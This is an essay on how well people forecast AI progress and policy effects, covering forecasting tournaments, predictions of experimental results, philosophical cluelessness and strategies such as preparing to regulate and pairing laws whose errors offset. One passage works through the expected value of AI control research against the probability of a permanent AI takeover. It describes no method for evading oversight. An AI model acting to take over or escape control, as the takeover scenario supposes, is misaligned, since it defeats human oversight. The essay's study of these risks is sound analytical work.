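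The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines removed only 10,000. So it would not have helped to assume that every technology arrives sooner than forecasters think.

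Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that it was more accurate than predicting a continued trend.

### How far apart informed people still are

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same assumption,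 experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039, which is about a 20 percent chance (0.8 × 0.25) without that assumption.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This milestone is harder in most respects than the panel's, yet the project considered it more likely by the end of 2027 than the panel considered its own by 2039.

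Six months of news may explain part of this gap. The panel's experts had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

AI progress also surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that most of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent.

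Earlier the group had been wrong in the other direction. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, made detailed predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They deserve credit for making checkable predictions and publishing the errors. But people who study AI timelines full time changed their minds this much in three months, so nobody else should be very sure of a date either. The latest revision may not last, because METR's estimate is also rough. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

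Disagreement about when the most powerful AI will arrive can lead people to disagree about whether a policy does more good than harm. This happens with chip controls, which may backfire if that AI arrives only after China has built up its own chip industry.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments can be used to score forecasts of an action's effects, because a control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the action. In one of the best-known studies, *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 people online press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They motivated people in different ways, such as different rates of pay, donations to charity or comparisons with other participants. They then showed 208 academic experts the average scores under three rates of pay and asked them to predict the average scores under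 15 other treatments.

The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, missed by about 5 percent, and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Averaging five forecasts removed most of the large errors. DellaVigna and Pope also found that neither professors with more citations nor people who had published on the treatment in question made better forecasts.

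A policymaker often needs to know only which of two options will work better. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was about 0.4 for a typical expert and 0.83 for the experts' average forecast. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical expert would pick the better of two treatments about 64 percent of the time, and the average forecast would do so about 82 percent of the time. Online workers with no training in economics ranked the treatments even better as a group, with a correlation of 0.95, though they misjudged how many points people would score.

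The key-pressing task was unusually easy in one respect, because the experts already knew three of the results. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) predicted the other 15 by drawing straight lines between those three. These predictions were about as accurate as the typical economist's, even though Bowen assumed that people respond only to their own pay.

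Forecasters did worse with programmes outside the laboratory. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science*, tested more than 50 programmes that encouraged members of a gym chain to exercise. Impartial judges could not predict which would work best. According to *Megastudies*, a review of such large trials, 61,293 people took part. About 45 percent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 percent, and the best one gave people tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

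Bowen compared predictions with results for this study and two others.

| Experiment | Forecasters | Average predicted effect | Average measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes to encourage exercise | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra gym visits a week | About 0.17 extra visits a week |
| Text messages about flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 |
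| Trials by two of the largest "nudge units" (teams that apply behavioural science) in the United States | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 percentage points more people doing what the trial encouraged | 1.6 |

In all three cases the forecasters were right on average that the programmes would help. But they overestimated the effects so much, by a factor of 15 for the gym, that always predicting zero would have given smaller squared errors. A forecast of zero doesn't predict whether a programme will help or harm, so a score for predicting the size of effects can be a poor guide to accuracy about their direction, and vice versa.

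DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same optimism on a larger scale. They collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Specialists were no more accurate about their own field than other people, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

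AI systems can now make these predictions too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its average squared error was 47 percent smaller than if it had always predicted zero. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict, which is useful for deciding where to run a real experiment.

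### Why a right direction in an experiment proves little

Researchers seldom test programmes they expect to do harm. Relatively few of the 1,459 effects in Vivalt's full sample were bad for the people concerned, so always predicting a benefit would usually have been right. The same prediction would be less reliable for an AI policy with several strong effects in opposing directions.

The direction of an effect is harder to predict when the outcome is further from what the programme changes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports on a trial across 63 countries that tested ways of influencing what people think and do about climate change. One treatment, correcting people's mistaken ideas about what others believe, had no effect on people's own beliefs or their support for climate policies, and it reduced the effort they put into a task that planted trees. The other treatments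 had average effects on tree planting that ranged from nearly zero to negative. The researchers could see that effects went in the wrong direction because they measured behaviour as well as beliefs in the same study.

Overestimating a policy's intended effect can also lead people to get the sign of its net effect wrong if a side effect works in the opposite direction. Suppose people expect a law to lower AI risk by 10 units through its intended effect and raise it by 5 through a side effect, for a net reduction of 5. If the intended effect is only a third as large as they expect, as it was for the average nudge in the American trials, the law lowers risk by 3.3 units and raises it by 5, for a net increase of 1.7.

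If people exaggerate the side effect as much as the intended benefit, the sign of the predicted net effect stays the same. But Bowen suggests that people overestimate the effects of treatments because they think about the treatment and forget everything else that influences behaviour. If so, supporters of a law will tend to exaggerate its intended benefit, and opponents who have spent months thinking about one side effect will tend to exaggerate that side effect.

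### Why nobody has a good score for signs

To judge whether an intervention would help or harm, a forecaster has to make a conditional forecast, giving the probability of a catastrophe with the intervention and the probability without it. If a forecaster expects a 9 percent risk with a law and 10 percent without it, and the law passes, nobody will find out what would have happened without it.

In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also argue for a slowdown. If governments and companies take their advice, the assumption will be false and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

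Even the branch that does happen gives very little information about the risk of a rare event. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe over ten years at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, ten years without a catastrophe are only 1.1 times as likely on the first view as on the second. Measuring the law's effect would take far more evidence. If the law cut the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, an observer would need about 2,800 worlds with the law and 2,800 without it to have a 90 percent chance of seeing fewer catastrophes in the worlds with the law.

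Even accurate conditional forecasts can give the wrong sign for a policy's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2 percent risk. A law would cut either risk by a quarter. But governments are more likely to act when they see danger, so the law has an 80 percent chance of passing in the dangerous case and a 20 percent chance in the safe one. The probability of catastrophe is then (0.8 × 15) + (0.2 × 1.5) = 12.3 percent if the law passes and (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 2) = 5.6 percent if it doesn't. Someone who took the difference between these two correct forecasts to be the law's effect would think the law more than doubled the risk.

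Forecasting also gets harder the further away the outcome is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has scored political experts since the 1980s, and in his early work their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range forecasting can therefore sometimes work, but Tetlock deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly. His experts were also predicting events, not the effects of policies.

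In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and they could rarely be compared with predictions from a simple rule. We therefore don't know whether people can forecast that far ahead, and nobody can cite a good track record as a reason to trust a prediction about AI risk in the 2040s.

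Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so a natural alternative is to trust people who do well on short-run questions. The 2022 tournament found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about the main threats to humanity by 2100. With only 38 questions, the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, there is no evidence yet that a forecaster's good record on elections or benchmarks is a reason to trust their views on AI risk.

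### Ways to build a better record

Forecasters can get quicker feedback by predicting intermediate outcomes, such as how many chips Huawei will make or how many fellows will still work in AI safety after two years. People on both sides of the dispute over chip controls made fairly good predictions about chips and worse ones about models, which suggests their reasoning about models needs work. AI forecasters could make it practical to answer hundreds of such questions about every major proposal.

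A good record of forecasting intermediate outcomes gives more confidence in some of the links between an intervention and AI risk. Suppose an argument has five links and someone has a 90 percent chance of being right about the direction of each. The probability that the whole argument has the right direction is then 0.66. If checked forecasts made three of the links certain, that probability would rise to ½(1 + 0.8²) = 0.82. Raising it further would require better evidence about the other two links, which are usually the ones closest to the catastrophe.

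Random decisions would solve the problem that governments act when they see danger. If a coin toss decided whether the law in the example passed, the risk would be 8.25 percent with the law and 11 percent without it, so correct conditional forecasts would show that the law helps. No government will decide a national AI law this way, but a funder could make some small decisions at random. It could ask forecasters about each of 200 borderline grants, announce that a lottery will decide ten of them, chosen at random, and score only the forecasts for those ten. Forecasters would then have a reason to estimate each grant's effects, because their forecasts would count only when the funding decision revealed nothing about the grant.

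Fellowships could go further and hold a lottery among all applicants near the cut-off. If 80 of 100 winners but only 60 of 100 losers went into AI safety work, the difference would be about three times as large as chance normally produces. The lottery would measure the fellowship's effect on careers, so predictions of that effect could be scored. Like any trial of a fellowship, it would not measure the effect on AI risk. It would also miss effects on people outside the lottery, such as a rival company speeding up because its competitor has hired more staff.

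The easiest remedy is for people to write down, before an intervention begins, the channels through which they expect it to have effects, with a direction and a rough size for each. Social scientists already record predictions before results come in. BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results* describes a platform for this and argues that collecting predictions systematically would show how results differ from what researchers expected. For an AI policy, each channel needs a prediction that somebody can check later, such as "Chinese factories will make fewer than 500,000 AI chips next year" rather than the vaguer "China will adapt."

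If the Commerce Department had done this in October 2022, analysts could now compare its expectations about smuggling, rental and domestic production with what happened, and count the channels it missed. With a few dozen such records, they could make the first real estimate of how many channels people typically overlook, and check whether people tend to exaggerate the channels that favour their own side. They still could not establish that anyone had the net sign right, because they would have to guess how much each channel had changed the probability of a catastrophe.

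## How to decide when the sign cannot be worked out

Careful records of past predictions might one day show how many channels people tend to miss, but a legislator voting on an AI law this year can't wait for them. If the law could strongly raise AI risk through some channels and strongly lower it through others, she may not be able to tell whether it lowers the risk in expectation. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and they disagree about whether it leaves her any reason to vote one way rather than the other.

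### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considered someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both of them then arrive everywhere a little later that day, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that evening, and even a short delay changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

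These effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If each of 10,000 later effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady did more good than harm.

The unforeseeable effects of helping someone need not change the decision to help. For every story in which helping leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the decision depends on the direct benefit of helping. Greaves called such cases "simple cluelessness".

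Greaves's argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Critics object that the principle contradicts itself. If you know nothing about a book on a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are red and not red, but one in ten if you list ten colours. Greaves replied that the principle needs limits, but that doctors couldn't interpret medical trials without some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

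In complex cases, there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one option would tend to be much better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of bed nets, which charity evaluators value mainly for the young children they save from malaria. But those children will have children of their own, and a fall in child deaths also changes how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good, and others that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical and rest on different evidence, so there is no reason to assume that they balance.

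Most disputed AI policies resemble the bed nets. For example, the argument that chip controls slow a dangerous rival rests on different facts from the argument that they build up the rival's industry.

### An expected effect between −2 and +3

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing law would leave only a few companies able to build the strongest AI. If the main danger is losing control of AI, the law lowers risk by 8 units. If the main danger is that a small group seizes power, the law raises it by 7. Let *p* be the probability that loss of control is the main danger. The expected reduction in risk is

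8*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 7.

If the evidence doesn't favour any one value of *p* between one third and two thirds, the expected reduction can be anything from −2 to +3. Real disagreements are often wider. Rob Wiblin has said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

An orthodox Bayesian would tell the legislator to settle on one value of *p* and vote accordingly. That would give her an expected sign, but a colleague with the same evidence could settle on another value and get the opposite sign. Choosing the middle of the range, *p* = ½, gives +0.5, but there is no reason in the evidence to favor that value.

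Greaves explored the alternative of representing a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise. A person with imprecise beliefs needs a new rule for choosing, because the functions rank the options differently. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another option beats it on every function, so the legislator may vote either way. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option beats it on any function. Each vote loses to the other on some functions, so neither is permissible. The liberal rule is less demanding, but it doesn't help her choose.

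An unsettled sign is different from an expected effect of zero. If the law's effect were exactly zero, an amendment that removed one more unit of risk would make the law worth passing. But if the effect could be anywhere from −2 to +3, the same amendment would move the range to between −1 and +4, and the sign would still be unsettled. An amendment would have to improve the result by more than 2 units to settle it.

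### The argument from unawareness

Using a set of probability functions still requires people to know what they are assigning probabilities to. In *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni collected warnings from AI safety specialists that their field's work could do harm. He doubted that anyone can weigh those harms against the benefits precisely enough to say whether a project's expected effect is positive or negative "without making an arbitrary call".

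This doubt rests on a longer argument, addressed to people who want to do good impartially, for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. Its first premise is that such a person has a reason to prefer an action only if they expect its total consequences to be better. But nobody has thought of all the consequences that matter, and people can describe the ones they have thought of only coarsely. For example, "humans stay in control of AI" covers futures with wise governments and futures with cruel ones, and how good that outcome is depends on how much weight each kind gets. The evidence doesn't determine the weights, so any precise choice is arbitrary, and different reasonable choices give the net effect different signs. DiGiovanni concludes that an impartial altruist should suspend judgment about the net effect.

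Extrapolating from known considerations isn't a reliable way to work out the sign, because they aren't a random sample. People notice what interests them and what their colleagues discuss, and it is unclear which way this biases the result.

DiGiovanni worked through an example with guessed numbers. It concerned AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have bad aims. Suppose that the research makes a permanent AI takeover 2 percentage points less likely. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future under benevolent humans, 0.1 to one under malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. He scored the AI future at 0.7, the malevolent one at −0.2 and everything else at 0. If the benevolent future scores 2, the research has an expected value of

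(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future scores only 0.2, the result falls to −0.0122, so changing one guess about how well benevolent humans would run the universe is enough to reverse the sign.

This calculation measures the value of the whole future, not just AI risk. In both versions, the research makes a takeover 2 percentage points less likely and malevolent human rule 0.1 percentage points more likely, so AI risk falls as long as few of the other outcomes are also AI catastrophes. This part of the argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who only wants to prevent a catastrophe. Another part still does, because DiGiovanni also thought that the research could make a takeover up to 1 percentage point more likely, for instance by making companies complacent.

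### Verdicts that changed sign

DiGiovanni argues, mostly from past examples, that important considerations remain undiscovered. Telling people how intelligent farm animals are seemed sure to help animals until campaigners realised that some people would switch to eating smaller animals, and so eat more of them. Technological progress has been good for people for centuries, but it may now leave less time to make AI safe. In 2024, many people worried about AI risk became more favourable to a nationalised American project to build the most powerful AI before China. But if China has too few chips to build it first, the project might mainly make a coup easier. Another of DiGiovanni's examples is the early warnings about AI that helped to start today's leading AI companies.

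Critics reply that people knew about several of these problems early on. Animal advocates were discussing the switch to smaller animals by 2007, and at a conference in 2015, someone argued that a leading AI safety institute was doing net harm by drawing attention to powerful AI. So, in the critics' view, the people who went ahead underestimated a danger they already knew about. DiGiovanni answers that they knew of it only in outline, and might have given it more weight if they had seen in detail how the harm would happen.

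Both accounts are reasons to distrust a confident verdict, but keeping score of predictions helps mainly with channels that people already know about.

### Whether suspending judgment goes too far

Greaves herself doesn't think that imprecision undermines the case for work on AI risk. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), she and MacAskill argued that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They took unawareness seriously, and imagined medieval altruists who spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they had no idea what science would do for humanity. But they thought an ordinary analysis could include a catch-all possibility for everything nobody has considered. Failing to think of something is then much like lacking any other information, and an action can still be the best one given what people know.

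Greaves and MacAskill also asked how pessimistic somebody would have to be to think AI safety work does less good than bed nets. Suppose only 10¹⁴ people will ever live in the future, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and $1 billion would reduce that chance by 0.001 percent of its value. The money would save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per $100. They considered this combination of assumptions unreasonable. They also doubted that any reasonable set of probability functions would include it, though they were less sure of this.

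DiGiovanni answers that Greaves and MacAskill underestimated how easily the work could backfire. Their calculation supports him, because it multiplies three positive numbers and so can never come out negative. It shows that the benefit is probably large if the work reduces the risk at all, but if the work might increase the risk, the huge number of future people makes the possible harm just as large. They did address the sign elsewhere, calling it "overly pessimistic" to think that success is no more likely than counterproductive results. That judgment is about AI safety funding in general, and it is more convincing for some projects than for others.

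DiGiovanni also objects to treating the catch-all as neutral. Suppose you assume that everything you haven't thought of affects two options equally, then discover a new drawback of one of them. That should probably change your view of what is still undiscovered, but nobody knows by how much. The earlier calculation made the same assumption when it took side channels to average zero, and a small average harm was enough to undo its result.

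Some safety researchers reply that unforeseeable effects are no reason to stop working on a problem. Suppose two equally skilled teams have an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game, and one studies the rulebook while the other watches television. The first team gets no feedback and may come up with some bad ideas, but any sensible person would still bet on it. Likewise, it is surely better for somebody to think about what happens when a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in an AI system's goal than for nobody to.

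DiGiovanni accepts reasoning like this for familiar goals, where people understand how things work and have often succeeded before, but he thinks the arrival of very powerful AI is too unfamiliar for it. One of the warnings he collected, from Wei Dai, shows how preparation could backfire. Dai argued that companies and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it has obvious safety problems, so solving those problems could bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the obscure ones.

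The board game also has no third player who speeds up when the first team does well. The analogy fits research that mostly stays within safety, such as a paper on sign errors, much better than it fits work that improves AI products. Dai's warning applies to some of that safety research too, but only if leaving the problem unsolved would have delayed a release, which seems unlikely for many small pieces of research.

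Other critics complain that suspending judgment gives no guidance. If no option is better than another, they say, people may as well carry on as before, in case the argument is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that this confuses an effect whose sign can't be worked out with an effect of zero. If his argument showed only that an action probably did nothing, the small chance of doing good could break the tie, but it can't when there is also a chance of doing great harm and no way to weigh the two. He adds that people still have other reasons to act, such as honesty, compassion and care for those close to them.

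This is a fair answer for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't help the legislator much, since honesty and compassion are compatible with either vote. She might instead set aside the effects she can't weigh and vote on those she can. A donor could likewise fund bed nets because they certainly save children, and ignore their other effects. DiGiovanni doubts this approach because people can divide up the effects in many ways, and different divisions favour different actions. For a public official the division is less arbitrary, because a law or a job description often specifies which effects she is responsible for. An official in charge of preventing engineered pandemics can support DNA screening without a view on the long-run future of humanity. A job description helps less when the job is to reduce AI risk as a whole, because the conflicting channels all fall within it.

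### Preparing to regulate instead of regulating

Several strategies seem likely to be useful whichever way the uncertain effects turn out. In the most developed proposal, *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that democratic governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. This is partly because they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run chance of a catastrophe, since authoritarian states would continue. They also think governments have a poor record of predicting what a new technology will need. But they think governments need to start preparing now, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years.

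The proposed measures are mostly modest. Developers would report test results and security measures to a federal agency, publish what isn't sensitive, and submit to outside audits. Employees could report a serious danger even if no law had been broken. Governments would pay for more testing of models, set security standards, and hire more experts than they need today, perhaps with a reserve of industry specialists for emergencies. Congress would leave the definition of a frontier model to an agency that can revise it, rather than fix it in a statute, and would not override state AI laws until it had a replacement.

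Winter and Bullock take the radical position that spending should be almost unlimited. They argue that, given what is at stake, a 5 percent chance of some benefit justifies a measure even if it has a 95 percent chance of being useless. This is true only if the measure can't do harm. As with Muehlhauser's riskier grant, a large enough possible harm makes the expected value negative, and spending more then lowers it further.

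The most obvious risk of such measures is that whoever ends up using them could do harm. Karnofsky made this objection in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*. It makes sense for a company that doesn't know what to do to keep its options open, because it will choose among them itself. But giving a government an option is "not a neutral intervention", since nobody knows who will be in power or what they will want. People worried about AI have sometimes wanted governments to have more power over it and sometimes less.

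Winter and Bullock anticipated the objection that a regulator with new powers may imagine problems that call for them, and that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. They therefore left expanded emergency powers out of their proposal, though such powers had long been a central interest of the field. They pointed to the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, people might want the government to have those same powers. For most of the other measures, they rely on oversight by elected officials, and they suggest governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

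The objection matters more when misuse could do more damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power to halt AI training removes 10 units of risk if a government uses it well and adds 10 if a government abuses it. The power is worth creating only if good use is more likely than abuse, and few people can predict that over several elections. Now suppose that a skilled testing agency removes 3 units if the government uses it well and adds 1 if it doesn't. The agency is worth having as long as the chance of good use is above 25 percent, and a legislator could be confident of that while being very unsure about future governments. So preparing to regulate avoids much of the problem for measures like testing and whistleblower protection, but the effect of a power to stop or take over AI development still depends on who holds it next.

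### Trials, information and capacity

A trial limits the harm from a wrong guess if the harm shows up before it becomes permanent and somebody is willing to stop the trial. Either condition can fail. Once an open model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Washington can repeal a chip control in a day, but the factories China has built in response will remain. Regulations also tend to outlast the reasons for them. Legislators could write a law to expire unless it is renewed, but Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. Many expiring laws would therefore lapse whether or not they had worked.

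A trial, like a lottery for fellowships, misses most effects on outsiders. A two-year trial of mandatory testing could show how many faults the tests found, but probably not whether delayed releases had helped a less careful rival.

Gathering information can settle the sign if it leaves only estimates on one side of zero. In the licensing example, evidence that put *p* between 50 and 60 percent would give an expected reduction in risk of between 0.5 and 2, so the law would be worth passing at any value in that range. Evidence that put *p* between 40 and 55 percent would leave a range of −1 to +1.25, and the legislator still wouldn't know whether to expect the law to reduce risk. Before paying for research, it is worth checking whether any plausible result would change the vote.

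Collecting information usually takes little effort. Winter and Bullock say an earlier American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. But information can be misused, most obviously if a rival obtains technical details, so it matters who receives it. Even extensive reporting may also miss a channel that nobody has thought to ask about.

Building capacity means training researchers, saving money or gaining influence so that people who know more can decide later. It is a natural choice for a funder who lacks a clear strategy, and Muehlhauser has described ending up with mostly this kind of work. DiGiovanni doubts that its sign can be worked out either. Movements attract people with other aims, and gaining influence in one government may speed up the AI race. If a donor saves money and others copy the decision, an urgent project may go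 unfunded. Research into one question also draws attention away from others.

These side effects do not all deserve the same weight. Money saved for whatever looks best in 2030 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, whereas a few hundred more AI researchers could noticeably speed up progress. But savings are useful only if there is still time to spend them well. A donor who expects the decisive period to come in 2027 gains little by waiting until 2030 and gives up the chance to influence that period.

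### Combining measures whose errors offset

Two measures with unsettled signs can sometimes make a package with a settled one. Take the licensing law again, with its expected reduction in risk of 15*p* − 7. Suppose that a second law spreads control over the strongest AI among more organisations. It lowers risk by 8 units if the main danger is a seizure of power, and raises it by 7 if the main danger is losing control of AI. Its expected reduction is 8 − 15*p*, which also ranges from −2 to +3. The two together give

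(15*p* − 7) + (8 − 15*p*) = 1,

whatever the value of *p*. Two legislators who will never agree about the main danger could both vote for the package.

| Probability that loss of control is the main danger | Licensing law | Law that spreads control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| One half | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Two thirds | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The package guarantees less than the 3 units that a legislator who was sure of *p* = ⅔ could expect from the licensing law alone. The guarantee also requires the two laws to fail in opposite circumstances, whereas measures that share an assumption fail together. Real laws would not match this neatly, and two laws that have opposite effects may cancel out. The package works here only because each law does slightly more good when it is needed than harm when it isn't, and people would have to estimate that difference.

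The package's sign also becomes uncertain again if opponents weaken the second law. If they halve its effect, the total becomes 7.5*p* − 3, which ranges from −0.5 to +2. Companies that would profit from licensing have an incentive to support the first law and fight the second. Legislators could guard against this by putting both in a single bill. Similarly, when Congress overrides state laws, it usually passes the new federal rules in the same bill.
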